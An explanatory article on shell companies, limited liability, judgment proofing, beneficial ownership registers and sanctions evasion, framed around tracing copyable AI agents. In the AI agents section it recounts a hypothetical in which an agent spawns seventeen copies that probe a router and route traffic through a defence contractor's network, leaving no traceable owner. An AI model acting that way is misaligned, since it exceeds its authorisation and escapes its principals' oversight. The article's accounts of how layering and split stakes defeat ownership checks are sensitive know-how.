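# Shell companies, beneficial ownership registers and the control of copyable AI agents

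## What are shell companies, beneficial owners and copyable AI agents?

A shell company is a legally registered company with little or no business, staff or assets of its own. Shells have ordinary commercial uses, but people also use them to hide who owns money, to limit what an injured person can collect, and to trade despite sanctions. Because a company costs little to form, one owner can have many. Governments have responded with beneficial ownership rules, which require a company to name the human being who ultimately owns or controls it, often in a register that a public authority keeps.

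An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, making contracts or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. Anyone with access to an agent can start another copy faster than a founder can register a company. Several legal scholars and legislators have therefore proposed registers, identifiers or special company forms for agents, and much of what they propose comes from company law.

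### Companies as legal persons

A company is a legal person, which means that it can own property, owe debts and go to court under its own name. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs the many American businesses incorporated in that state, gives every corporation the power to hold property, make contracts, borrow, and sue and be sued in its corporate name. A corporation also has perpetual succession, which means that it continues to exist when a shareholder dies or sells their shares. If a delivery corporation buys a van, the corporation owns the van and the shareholders own only their shares. If the seller isn't paid, the seller sues the corporation.

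Most of the examples below concern the limited liability company (LLC), a more flexible American form whose owners are called "members". An LLC is also a legal person. Under the *Powers* section of the Wyoming Statutes, for instance, it can sue and be sued in its own name.

According to *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 2000), any firm needs two things to deal with suppliers, staff and customers. Someone must have the authority to commit the firm, and there must be a pool of assets that creditors can claim if the firm breaks its promises. A sole trader has both, since she can sign for herself and creditors can claim everything she owns. A company also has both, but its pool of assets is separate from its owners' property. This separation, which Hansmann and Kraakman call asset partitioning, is what a company adds to an ordinary set of contracts. It works in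 two directions.

Suppose Ruth Kessler owns an LLC that runs a bakery. The bakery has ovens and cash worth $200,000, and Ruth has a house worth $500,000. If the bakery fails owing its suppliers $300,000, the suppliers share the $200,000 and lose the other $100,000, because they cannot take Ruth's house. This is limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose what they put in but do not owe its debts. Now suppose the bakery is doing well but Ruth cannot pay her personal debts. Her creditors cannot take the ovens. At most they can take over her stake in the business, and the bakery's suppliers still have first claim on its assets.

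Hansmann and Kraakman regard the shield around the company's own assets as the essential protection, although limited liability is better known. An owner could cap her liability in each contract the business signs. But to protect the ovens from her personal creditors by contract, she would need the agreement of every one of them, including those who have nothing to do with the bakery, so in practice only law can provide this shield. According to *Organizational Law as Commitment Device*, asset partitioning is now the dominant theory among business law scholars.

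Limited liability matters more, though, for the control of shell companies. Under Delaware's *Limited Liability Company Act*, an LLC's debts belong to the LLC alone, whether they arise from a contract, a tort (a civil wrong such as a negligent injury) or otherwise. No member or manager owes them "solely by reason of" being a member or manager. Because of the word "solely", members and managers can still be liable for wrongs they commit themselves. The Act also lets a person become the only member of an LLC without contributing anything to it, so the company can start out with no assets to pay its debts.

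Lawmakers have not always shielded owners from the debts of their business. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, shareholders of Californian corporations were liable from 1849 to 1931 for unpaid corporate debts in proportion to their holdings, so a shareholder with five percent of the shares owed five percent of the shortfall. Many American banks of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries had double liability, which meant that shareholders could lose their investment and also owe up to the par value of their shares. Partners in a modern American general partnership have no limited liability.

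### Chains of companies and the people behind them

A corporation can own shares in other companies and vote them, and it can found new companies. A company that another company owns or controls is a subsidiary, and the owner is its parent. Repeating the step produces a chain. Ruth might put a second company between herself and the bakery:

Ruth Kessler, a human being

↓ owns all of

Kessler Holdings LLC, which has no staff and no trade and holds only its stake in the bakery

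↓ owns all of

Mill Street Bakery LLC, which owns the ovens, employs the bakers and signs the contracts

Kessler Holdings fits the usual idea of a shell. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) defines a shell as an incorporated company with no independent operations, significant assets, ongoing business activities or employees. FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, produced the study jointly with the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units. The study distinguishes shells from front companies, which do real business and use it to disguise illicit money, and from shelf companies, which their founders set up and then leave dormant for a long period. The boundaries are loose in practice, since a holding company may own valuable shares and a shelf company can become a front once somebody starts trading through it.

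Ruth is the beneficial owner of both companies. *Coverage of corporate vehicles in beneficial ownership disclosure regimes*, a guide by Open Ownership, which advises governments on ownership disclosure, cites the Dutch definition of a beneficial owner, "the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company or other legal entity". A "natural person" is a human being, so Kessler Holdings can be the bakery's legal owner but never its beneficial owner. Anyone looking for the beneficial owner has to follow the chain of ownership until it reaches a human. The definition also covers control, and Open Ownership points out that a person may control a company through a relative or associate, with no written agreement and no shares. Each country's rules must settle how large a stake or how much influence counts.

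A nominee is a person or firm recorded as owner or director on behalf of someone else. Ruth could pay an employee of a company formation agent, a business that sets up companies for customers, to be listed as the manager of Kessler Holdings while she keeps making the decisions. Not all nominees are used to hide who is in control. In *Strong on risks, loose on solutions* (2022), the campaign group Tax Justice Network accepts that an institutional investor may have a right to appoint one director to represent it on the board. The group wants the nominee to be licensed and the arrangement recorded, including the names of whoever made the appointment and that party's beneficial owners.

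### Why honest businesses use many companies

Hansmann and Kraakman illustrate the commercial case with a firm that runs a hotel chain and also owns oil fields. The firm could run both businesses as divisions of one corporation, or put each in its own subsidiary under a parent that holds only their shares. The same board would control the same assets either way. But a company that supplies linen to the hotels knows the hotel trade well enough to judge whether the chain is likely to pay, and knows nothing about oil. With separate subsidiaries, the hotel company's assets remain available to its own creditors after a disaster in the oil business, so the supplier takes less risk and can offer better terms.

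Lenders use the same device for large projects. To build a toll road, a sponsoring corporation often forms a new company that owns the road, collects the tolls and owes the loans. This separation, called ring-fencing, means that the lenders need to study only the road, and that if the road fails, its debts do not directly damage the sponsor's credit. Joint ventures often work similarly. Two businesses that want to cooperate on one product without merging can each take half of a new company. Property investors may put each building in its own company, so that a mortgage or lawsuit over one building does not reach the others. A company formed for one of these purposes may have no employees or office, and on paper it may look much like a company formed to hide a bribe.

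The separation has drawbacks even for honest firms. A subsidiary with its own small pool of assets goes bankrupt more readily than a division of a diversified company. A parent may also take the assets of a subsidiary that is heading for insolvency and leave its creditors with nothing. Courts have doctrines against this, such as veil piercing, which makes owners pay a company's debts despite limited liability, but Hansmann and Kraakman consider these protections far from perfect. Their argument concerns creditors who chose to deal with the company and could adjust their terms. Dividing a business among many companies looks much less benign for accident victims, such as a pedestrian hit by a subsidiary's truck, who made no such choice.

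### What a founder has to supply

To form an LLC under the Delaware Code, the founder files one short certificate that gives the company's name, the address of its registered office, and the name and address of its registered agent, a person or firm in the state who accepts legal papers for the company. The template in the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Certificate of Formation of a Limited Liability Company* (2023) has two numbered items and a space for the signature of one "authorized person", who need not be an owner. The company becomes a separate legal entity on filing, unless the certificate names a later date.

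The filing fee to form a Delaware LLC is $110. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *Division of Corporations Fee Schedule* (2026), in its August revision, lists additional charges of $50 for 24-hour service, $100 for same-day service, $500 for two-hour service and $1,000 for one-hour service. The time for ordinary filings depends on how many the office has to process, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Frequently Asked Questions*, but a correct filing is dated the day it arrives. After that, an LLC owes the state $300 a year in tax and files no annual report. A business with anything substantial to protect could therefore easily afford fifty Delaware LLCs, which would cost $5,500 in basic filing fees and $15,000 a year in tax, before the registered agent's charges.

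Wyoming is slightly cheaper. The Wyoming Secretary of State's *Instructions to Form or Register a New Business* lists a $100 fee for an LLC, plus $3.75 for filing online. A company whose name begins with the letter A must file on paper, because the rules on available names are complicated enough to need a manual check. Paper filings take up to 15 business days and can't be expedited for a fee, according to the agency's *Limited Liability Company Instructions* (2022). The paper form has spaces for the company's name, registered agent, mailing address and principal office, a contact person and email address, and an organizer's signature.

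Neither state's form has a space for the owners' names. A Delaware LLC must keep a current list of its members and managers, but the list stays in the company's own files, as does the operating agreement, which sets out the members' rights. A free search of Delaware's public record shows the company's name, file number, formation date, registered agent and a few details about its type. The registered agent must hold some information about a contact for the company, who may be an employee or a lawyer. Another law may require the company to report its owners to a government.

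States have a financial reason to keep forming a company easy. The Wyoming Secretary of State's *2021 Fee Study* (2021) described initial filings as central to bringing new business to the state and recommended leaving the $100 fee unchanged. The office's business division collected about $22.5 million in filing and annual report fees in fiscal year 2020, up from $20.6 million the year before.

### AI agents, instances and sub-agents

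Most current AI agents run on large language models. A large language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, which a developer produces once through expensive training. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own instructions and its own memory of what it has done. Two instances of the same model start out alike and diverge as they receive different tasks and information. An instance becomes useful as an agent when somebody connects it to tools, such as a web browser, a payment account or a computer on which it can run programs. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task.

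Starting another instance is quick because a commercial provider keeps the model loaded on chips in a data centre, and one loaded model can serve many instances at once. A new instance begins when a program sends the model a fresh set of instructions, which normally takes seconds. The user pays for the computing the instance uses, typically by the amount of text it reads and writes. Some developers publish their model files, and anyone who has such a file can copy it and run it on their own or rented chips. Loading the model then takes longer, and the number of chips limits how many instances can run, but there is still no certificate to sign or filing fee to pay. An agent with the right permissions can also start another instance with no human involved in that step.

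*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a hypothetical case to show how hard it can be to trace and count AI agents. A householder taps "yes" when an AI agent offers to improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, others consult a different company's AI, and a group of cheap open-source agents probes the router and nearby access points. Three months later, the FBI visits the house because the household's traffic has been running through a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist. An AI that gave a particular version number had approved the connection, but nobody will say whose AI it was. The number of agents involved is also unclear, because the original and its seventeen copies could count as eighteen agents or as one.

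Although the case is fictional, the technique it describes is real. Arbel and colleagues point to Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that can direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents on a single complex task. They distinguish two things a court or regulator might need to know about such a swarm. Thin identity means knowing which human or organisation is behind an AI's action, which they compare to the checks banks must make on their customers. Thick identity means knowing which instances form one actor with shared goals, so that a penalty reaches the actor that did the harm.

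Thin identity is close to what beneficial ownership rules require of companies. Unlike a company, an agent currently has no legal personality, and no state registry records when it starts or stops. But an investigator who traces a harmful act to an agent and finds another agent behind it has much the same task as one who follows a chain of LLCs to find the person behind them. Can rules written for companies, which are easy to create, also govern agents, which are even easier to copy?

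## How does dividing a business among many companies defeat liability?

An owner can avoid paying for harm, without hiding anything, by dividing a business among many companies. Even if every company is properly registered in the owner's real name, an accident victim may collect very little, because limited liability normally lets the victim claim only the assets of the company that caused the harm. The more companies the business is divided among, the fewer assets each one holds.

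### The arithmetic

Let L be the harm in dollars, p the chance that a court holds the business liable for it, and a the assets of the company that did the harm. The company cannot pay more than it has, so the expected payment is

p × min(L, a)

where min(L, a) is the smaller of L and a. If the owner divides total assets A equally among n companies, then a = A/n.

Suppose a trucking business owns twenty trucks worth $100,000 each and nothing else, so A is $2 million. Each year there is a 10 percent chance that one of the trucks causes an accident for which a court awards $1 million.

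| Companies | Assets of each | Paid after an accident | Expected payment per year | Expected loss left with victims per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| 2 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| 5 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| 10 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| 20 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |

Splitting the business in two saves the owner nothing, because either company could still pay the whole award. Once A/n falls below L, the expected payment is inversely proportional to the number of companies. The trucks are as dangerous as before, so the victims lose what the owner saves. At the Delaware prices given earlier, ten LLCs cost $1,100 to form and $3,000 a year in tax, and they save the owner $80,000 a year.

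The table leaves out insurance, which adds to a. It also covers only the case where one company is liable. If all ten had taken part in the same wrong, say by selling the same defective product, the victim could sue all ten, and dividing the business would achieve much less. The owner also doesn't have to divide the assets equally. With only two companies, the one that does the dangerous work can rent its trucks from its sister company and own almost nothing, which reduces a to nearly zero.

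### Walkovszky v. Carlton

New York taxi owners were dividing their fleets by the 1950s. In *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (1958), a state trial court decision, the Ackermans had split their cabs among 150 corporations, with two cabs in each. Instead of buying ordinary insurance, they filed a bond that guaranteed up to $5,000 for an injury to one person. The court inferred that they had formed the corporations so that a badly hurt victim could collect only from the bond and one corporation's two cabs.

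The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, considered a smaller fleet eight years later. A cab belonging to Seon Cab Corporation had run down John Walkovszky and severely injured him. According to Judge Fuld's majority opinion in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), Walkovszky alleged that William Carlton was a stockholder in ten corporations, including Seon, that each had two cabs, and that each cab carried only the $10,000 of liability insurance that the law required. He also alleged that the corporations shared financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garages. He sued all ten corporations and Carlton personally.

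Suppose each cab was worth $2,000 after its debts (an invented figure) and the injury came to $100,000. Seon could then pay $14,000 from its insurance and two cabs, while a single corporation with all twenty cabs could have paid $50,000. The true difference may have been smaller. Keating noted in his dissent in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* that the cabs were apparently mortgaged and that city law protected the taxi medallions, the valuable licences to operate, from judgments. He also wrote that the owners had continually drained the income out of the corporations. On those facts, even the pooled fleet might not have paid Walkovszky in full, which explains why Walkovszky wanted Carlton's own money.

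The court held, by five votes to two, that the complaint did not state a claim against Carlton personally. Fuld distinguished two arguments a victim may make. The first, which lawyers call enterprise liability, is that the company is a fragment of a larger business, in which case the larger business has to pay. The second is that the company is a dummy for a shareholder who is carrying on the business for himself, in which case the shareholder has to pay. Walkovszky had alleged facts that supported only the first argument, which would not make Carlton personally liable.

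Fuld did not think that having few assets and only the minimum insurance could justify personal liability. He reasoned that the same rule would apply to thousands of drivers who each owned one cab through a corporation, and that the legislature should raise the required insurance if it was too low. Keating replied that the legislature had set the minimum for people who could afford no more, and had not meant to protect owners who deliberately underfunded their corporations while the business earned enough to buy better insurance. He would have held a participating shareholder liable if a corporation serving the public started with too little capital for liabilities that were certain to arise, but not if an adequately funded corporation later ran into financial trouble.

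The majority let Walkovszky amend his complaint, and he did. In the New York Appellate Division's *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1968), four of five judges accepted the new version because it alleged that Carlton and the other owners were running the fleet in their individual capacities. The dissenter thought the additions were conclusions without facts. In a short memorandum, *Walkovsky v. Carlton* (1968), the New York Court of Appeals agreed with the four and added that Walkovszky would still have to prove his allegations at trial. Dividing the fleet blocked a claim based on thin assets alone but left open a claim based on how the owners had handled the money, though people often cite the case as a victory for the divided fleet.

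### Less care and less insurance

A limit on what a company can lose may leave a victim unpaid, and it also changes how the company behaves beforehand. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models this effect formally. A party is judgment-proof if it has too few reachable assets to pay what a court awards. Someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, since either takes everything. Such a party may take up an activity whose expected harm exceeds its benefits, and may spend too little on making it safe.

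The trucking business shows the second effect. Suppose better brakes would cost the whole fleet $30,000 a year and halve the chance of the $1 million accident, from 10 percent to 5 percent. They would prevent $50,000 of expected harm a year, so they are worth buying. An undivided company would save the full $50,000 and buy them. If five companies with $400,000 each share the fleet, the brakes save the owner only 5 percent of $400,000, or $20,000, so the owner doesn't buy them.

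That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing. If a court would count the brakes as proper care, buying them eliminates the expected $40,000 payment, so the owner of the five companies buys them after all. Shavell found more generally that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence but does not go away. With ten companies, the expected payment is $20,000, and the owner skips the brakes under either rule.

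Insurance does not solve the problem by itself, because judgment-proof parties have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 insures against the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that somebody else would otherwise have borne. In Shavell's model, parties with few enough assets buy no cover, even if they dislike risk. Those who buy it may become less careful unless the insurer can observe their precautions and set the premium accordingly.

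The same reasoning applies to companies run by AIs. Arbel and colleagues expect these companies to take precautions because paying damages would use up resources the AIs need for their goals. That incentive is weaker if the company that owes the damages holds very little.

### Can large firms make themselves judgment-proof?

The taxi fleets were small businesses, but LoPucki (1996) argued in *The Death of Liability* that large firms could do the same and that more of them soon would. He compared the liability system to a poker game in which players can win without putting chips in the pot, where the chips are the assets that a court could take. Firms had left their assets within a court's reach partly out of habit and partly because shielding them required complicated legal structures and a great deal of record keeping. He argued that computers had made the records cheap to keep, and that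 once some large firms shielded their assets, competition would push others to follow.

In LoPucki's main examples, one company holds the assets and another does the work that could lead to a lawsuit. Suppose a manufacturer, Operations, sells goods on credit, so its customers always owe it money. It creates a subsidiary, Finance, which borrows from a bank to buy those debts. Operations passes the cash to its shareholders and carries on business as usual. A defective product then injures someone, who wins a judgment against Operations. The victim can seize Operations' shares in Finance, but a company's creditors are paid before its shareholders. Finance must therefore repay the bank first, and the victim gets what is left, which may be nothing.

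In asset securitization, the firm sells income-producing assets to a separate entity, which pays for them with money raised from outside investors. Courts are even less likely to disregard this entity, because outsiders own it or have lent to it. In LoPucki's extreme example, Exxon sells everything it owns, leases it all back and pays out the proceeds. It then operates as before but has no assets for a court to take. His argument concerned only tort victims and others whose claims arise by law. A bank that lends to a small company, by contrast, can protect itself by demanding the owner's personal guarantee.

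White (1998), in *Corporate judgment proofing*, tested the prediction on Compustat, a database of accounts from almost all American public companies. If firms were stripping themselves of assets, their accounts should show more secured debt, fewer assets for each dollar of liabilities and less insurance. Schwarcz (1999), in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing*, reports White's results. The number of companies with significant secured debt was falling, the median firm consistently held about $1.75 of assets for each dollar it owed, and liability insurance did not change significantly between 1981 and 1995. White also looked at 22 randomly chosen companies in risky lines of business and found no significant trend towards more subsidiaries.

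These figures are strong evidence against a general flight from liability among public companies. They are much weaker evidence about how assets are spread inside a corporate group, because Compustat reports a parent and its subsidiaries as one business. A group could have ample assets overall and keep nearly all of them out of the subsidiary that handles the dangerous chemicals. LoPucki had some evidence that it matters which company holds the assets. In nine of the 43 largest bankruptcy reorganisations of the 1980s, unsecured creditors recovered substantially different percentages depending on which company in the group owed them money. White also concentrated on public companies because he thought few private ones could do enough harm to create a serious social problem. That focus leaves out the taxi fleets.

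Schwarcz agreed with White that liability would survive, but for a different reason. A firm that sells its assets to a stranger gets cash of equal value, which a victim can claim. The firm becomes judgment-proof only when it gives the cash to its shareholders, and an outside buyer gains little by helping with that. The sale can also incur a large tax bill. At the rate then in force, a company could owe $3.5 million on a $10 million gain. Deals between companies under the same owner face no such resistance, and Schwarcz accepted that they were the more likely route, although he thought existing law regulated them well enough. Listokin (2008) later found that firms with high exposure to tort claims had unusually little secured debt, the opposite of what we would expect if firms were borrowing against their assets to defeat victims' claims.

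The evidence for evasion is stronger among small firms. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers such as toxic substances at work, where disease may appear decades after exposure and lead to very large damages. A big manufacturer can hand the hazardous stage of production to a small separate company, which may have closed by the time anyone falls ill. To test whether this happened, they ran a regression on the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when the liability rules changed. They linked the changes to substantial shifts in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors, and concluded that this kind of divestiture may be a significant problem. The evidence is indirect, because a count of new firms doesn't show whether a company was formed to absorb claims or is a specialist that does dangerous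 work well.

### How often courts set the company aside

The best-known remedy is veil piercing, in which a court makes the owners pay the company's debts. *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Thompson 1991) was the first large count of these cases, covering about 1,600 reported decisions through 1985. Courts pierced the veil in 40.18 percent of them, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons.

Courts pierced the corporate veil less often in the situations that matter most here. As LoPucki reports Thompson's figures, they did so in 43 percent of cases against individual shareholders and 37 percent of cases against corporate ones. The rate was about 31 percent in tort cases and about 26 percent in tort cases within a corporate group, so accident victims did worse than plaintiffs in general. These are percentages of reported decisions. Many victims settle or never sue, and a lawyer may not bring a weak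 claim, so the figures do not measure an ordinary victim's chance of holding the owner liable.

They still allow a rough test. Suppose the trucking business has ten companies under one parent, and a victim who wins against one of them has a 26 percent chance of collecting from the rest of the group. The victim gets $200,000 for certain and a 26 percent chance of the other $800,000, which averages $408,000. The expected payment rises from $20,000 a year to $40,800, still less than half of what an undivided company would pay.

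Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen (2015), in *If the Veil Doesn't Fit*, looked at thirty years of cases and found lower piercing rates than Thompson had. But when they combined the data from the studies since his, they found no significant downward trend and no evidence that the 2008 financial crisis had changed the courts' attitude.

Courts rarely pierce the corporate veil because of inadequate capital alone. LoPucki concluded that a careful planner could nearly always underfund the dangerous company and win, provided that the other usual grounds for piercing were absent. Gevurtz (2025), in *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?*, examined more than 300 recent decisions that upheld piercing. In about three-quarters of them, the court could rationally have found that the owners had deceived creditors or siphoned assets out of the company. Gevurtz offers this as evidence that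 piercing is more rational than its critics say. It also suggests that an owner who keeps honest books but never puts much money in has less to fear from a piercing claim.

Enterprise liability is narrower because it doesn't reach the owners' personal wealth, but it undoes the division directly. If a court treats the ten trucking companies as one business, a is $2 million again. Fuld described an earlier New York case, *Mangan v. Terminal Transportation System*, in which four affiliated corporations owned the cabs while Terminal put its name on them, serviced them and dispatched them. The court held Terminal liable for an accident. Such results depend on evidence of how the companies ran, and courts often refuse to treat them as one business. LoPucki cites a 1990 federal appeal in which the owners had divided a haulage business among three corporations. The first hired the drivers, the second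 owned the trucks and the third owned the land. The first owed back pay, and the court refused to enforce the order against the other two, which had the assets.

### Clawing back assets, requiring insurance and charging shareholders

Voidable transfer law, which older cases call fraudulent conveyance law, lets creditors pursue transferred assets instead of people. In most American states, a creditor can ask a court to undo a transfer that the debtor made to hinder creditors, or one that brought the debtor too little in return and left the business with unreasonably small assets. If a trucking company pays all its cash to its parent after a crash, the payment is easy to challenge. The law helps creditors less when the company never had much, because there is no transfer to undo. LoPucki adds that when owners withdraw capital from a company that started with enough, the remedies are considerably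 weaker than those available through veil piercing.

Fuld left the remedy of compulsory insurance to the legislature. If the law requires cover for every vehicle, dividing the fleet among companies does not reduce it. Each trucking company would hold A/n plus the insurance, and a $1 million policy on each truck would pay the whole award whether there was one company or twenty. In Walkovszky's case, the required amount was too low. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that such requirements can improve decisions about risk but may keep out people who have few assets and would have done the activity well. Compulsory cover can weaken the incentive to take care when insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are. Insurers also generally do not cover deliberate wrongs.

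In 1991 Hansmann and Kraakman made the more radical proposal that shareholders lose limited liability for torts, though not for contracts. Each shareholder would owe unpaid damages in proportion to their holding. In *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, they defended the idea against the law professor Joseph Grundfest, who believed that investors would find ways round it. Schwarcz lists several problems that LoPucki had raised. Victims of a public company might have to pursue thousands of people who each owe a few dollars, and investors could hold their shares through trusts or through foreign companies that keep limited liability.

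These objections are much weaker against a fleet with one owner. Someone who owns all ten trucking companies would owe the whole shortfall, and the victim would have one person to sue, assuming the victim can find out who it is. The owner would then place another company between himself and the fleet. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar arrangement in *Anderson v. Abbott*, a case about the old double liability of bank shareholders that Keating's dissent relied on. The shareholders had exchanged their bank shares for shares in a holding company, which could not pay when the extra liability fell due. The Court accepted that they had acted in good faith but still held them personally liable, because otherwise any thinly funded company could have defeated the statute.

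### The Johnson & Johnson talc bankruptcies

Johnson & Johnson made the best-known recent attempt to confine liability to a new company. It faced tens of thousands of claims that its talc powder had caused cancer. In October 2021 it divided its consumer subsidiary under a Texas law that lets a company split in two and choose which successor takes which debts. One successor kept the business. The other, LTL Management, received the talc claims and filed for bankruptcy within days, which halted the lawsuits.

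Unlike Carlton's taxi companies, LTL had an agreement from Johnson & Johnson and the new consumer company to fund its talc debts up to a value of about $61.5 billion. Johnson & Johnson wanted to move the claims into a single bankruptcy settlement, and without the funding the claimants could have challenged the division as a transfer that left LTL unable to pay. But in January 2023 the federal Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ordered the bankruptcy case dismissed, because a company with that much support was not in financial distress. LTL filed again in April, within hours of the formal dismissal and with a reduced funding arrangement. A bankruptcy judge dismissed the second case that July on the same ground.

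Johnson & Johnson tried again in September 2024, through a Texas company called Red River Talc. It proposed a settlement of roughly $9 billion, on which claimants had already voted. On 31 March 2025 Christopher Lopez, a bankruptcy judge in Houston, rejected the plan. He found serious defects in the vote and held that the plan released claims against non-bankrupt companies without the claimants' proper consent. Johnson & Johnson said it would not appeal and would fight the claims in the ordinary courts. In December 2025 a Baltimore jury awarded one woman more than $1.5 billion against the company and its affiliates, and Johnson & Johnson said it would appeal.

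## How do chains of companies hide owners and defeat sanctions?

John Walkovszky knew whom to sue because William Carlton was openly a stockholder in the taxi companies. An owner who fears prosecution or sanctions usually also wants to keep his name off the record. He can put more companies between himself and his money, pay other people to appear as owners and directors, keep each recorded stake small, and form a new company when somebody exposes the old one. Many countries allow each of these steps, and honest businesses take some of them.

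### Companies in corruption cases

van der Does de Willebois, Halter and colleagues (2011), in *The Puppet Masters*, examined 213 investigations of grand corruption, meaning large-scale corruption by senior officials or people with similar influence. They wrote it for the Stolen Asset Recovery Initiative, which the World Bank runs with the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. The investigations came from 80 countries. In 150 of them, or 70 percent, at least one company, trust or similar entity had helped to conceal who owned the money. Those 150 cases involved about $56.4 billion and 817 entities, more than five per case. At least 593 of the entities were companies. The United States was the most common place of registration, with 102 entities, followed by the British Virgin Islands with 91 and Panama with 50.

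The 70 percent describes the cases the team collected, not corruption in general. The team was looking for cases in which somebody had misused a company, and with a few exceptions it left out schemes worth less than $1 million. It worked mostly from documents in English, many of them American or British, which partly explains why the United States comes first. It also sought out cases from every region, so the sample was not random. It dropped some famous scandals because it could not find evidence about the companies involved. The $56.4 billion is the estimated proceeds of the 150 schemes, and some of that money may never have passed through a company. The sample also cannot include schemes that hid their owners completely, because those schemes would not have led to investigations of their owners.

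### Layers, nominees and small stakes

Suppose a minister takes bribes through a company in his own country. A company in a second country owns it, and companies in a third and a fourth country own that one. A prosecutor can demand records at home, but must ask foreign authorities for the rest through formal channels. The authorities in the second country may reply with only the names of two more companies. If getting records from each foreign layer took six months (an invented figure), a chain with four such layers would delay the prosecutor by two years, while the minister could move the money in a day.

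Real chains can be longer. Pavel Lazarenko, a former prime minister of Ukraine, and his associates used companies, accounts or transactions in twelve countries and territories, according to court findings and allegations that van der Does de Willebois and colleagues collected. But in just over a third of the researchers' cases, officials used entities formed where they lived.

Looking for a company's directors may not help the prosecutor either, because a director can also be a company. Of the 40 jurisdictions whose registries the team reviewed, twelve prohibited corporate directors and five restricted them. One bank compliance officer's rule of thumb was that if more than three layers separated an account from a human being, the customer had to show why the business needed them. Such a rule also catches honest customers, such as wealthy families that use several trusts and companies to keep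 their members' investments apart. Investigators with little experience of these arrangements tend to be too suspicious of them.

More than two-thirds of the 150 corruption cases involved a surrogate, someone who appeared as owner or manager in place of the real one. Some surrogates were professional nominees. To see how easily a customer could hire them, the researchers set up a Nevada corporation with nominee shareholders and a nominee director officially based in Panama, then opened an American bank account for it. The company and the account cost $3,695 in total, and the incorporation documents did not name the real owner. The owner of such a company keeps control through a private contract or a power of attorney, which lets him act in the company's name.

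Professional nominees also make owners harder to trace, because the public record often doesn't show whether a corporate shareholder is a nominee business or the next link in a chain. If it is the next link, the investigator needs to find out who owns it. If it is a nominee, its own shareholders are irrelevant, and the investigator needs the contract that shows who hired it. Asking the company directly is risky, because a nominee may warn its client.

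Nearly half of the cases involved informal front men, usually relatives or trusted associates. Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, moved illicit money through foreign entities in the names of his children, and a lawyer with ties to him controlled six more entities. A front man may have no contract with the owner, so investigators have to look for evidence of a personal connection. Kenneth Rijock, a money launderer turned financial crime consultant, described searching high-school yearbooks for a suspect's childhood friends.

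Surrogates also let an owner stay below a reporting threshold. Suppose a country requires companies to report anyone who owns at least 25 percent. The owner keeps 20 percent and gives 20 percent to each of four relatives, who vote as he tells them. He controls the whole company, yet nobody reaches 25 percent. A rule that adds the five stakes together would catch him, but only if whoever applies it knows that the relatives are acting for him. The same is true of a rule based on who controls the company.

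### Why a new company is not on the list

A sanctions list names people and companies. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main American list, and calls the people and companies under its strictest sanctions "blocked persons". Americans must freeze any property of a blocked person that they hold, and may not deal with that person without permission. Banks check for blocked persons by comparing their customers' names with the list.

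A newly formed company is a new legal person with a new name, so a check against the sanctions list finds no match, even if the company has taken over a sanctioned company's staff, office and customers. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes a company under sanctions for drug trafficking that reincorporated under a different name, with new nominal owners, and continued the same operations. Officials must identify the replacement, gather evidence and publish a decision to list it by name, while Delaware will form another LLC within an hour for $1,110, at the prices given earlier.

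OFAC's 50 Percent Rule deals with part of this problem. It blocks any company that is at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by blocked persons, even if the company is not on the sanctions list. The rule adds together the stakes of all blocked persons, but it counts a stake held through another company only if blocked persons own at least half of that other company.

To apply the rule, a bank starts at the top of the chain and works down. For each company, it adds up the stakes held by blocked persons and by companies it has already found to be blocked. If the total is at least 50 percent, that company is blocked, and its whole stake in the next company counts toward the next company's total.

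In OFAC's first example, a blocked person, X, owns half of company A, which owns half of company B. A is blocked because of X's stake. A's entire 50 percent of B then counts as blocked ownership, so B is blocked too.

Now suppose X owns 25 percent of A and 25 percent of B, and A and B each own half of a third company, C. Neither A nor B is blocked, because X owns less than half of each. Their stakes in C therefore don't count towards blocking it, and C isn't blocked either. X's economic share is the share of the bottom company's profits that X would receive if every company paid out all it earned. It is 25 percent in both the first chain (0.5 × 0.5) and the second (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5).

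| Ownership | X's economic share of the last company | Is the last company blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| X owns 50% of A; A owns 50% of B | 25% | Yes |
| X owns 25% each of A and B; A and B each own 50% of C | 25% | No |
| X owns 49% of A; A owns all of B | 49% | No |
| Five companies in a row, each half owned by the one above and the first half owned by X | about 3% | Yes |

The rule can follow a chain of any length, as long as every stake in it is at least half. But X can break the chain by selling one percent of A, and he loses very little if the buyer is his nephew. According to *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, an analysis by the American law firm Jenner & Block, OFAC has historically applied the rule to ownership on paper, not to control.

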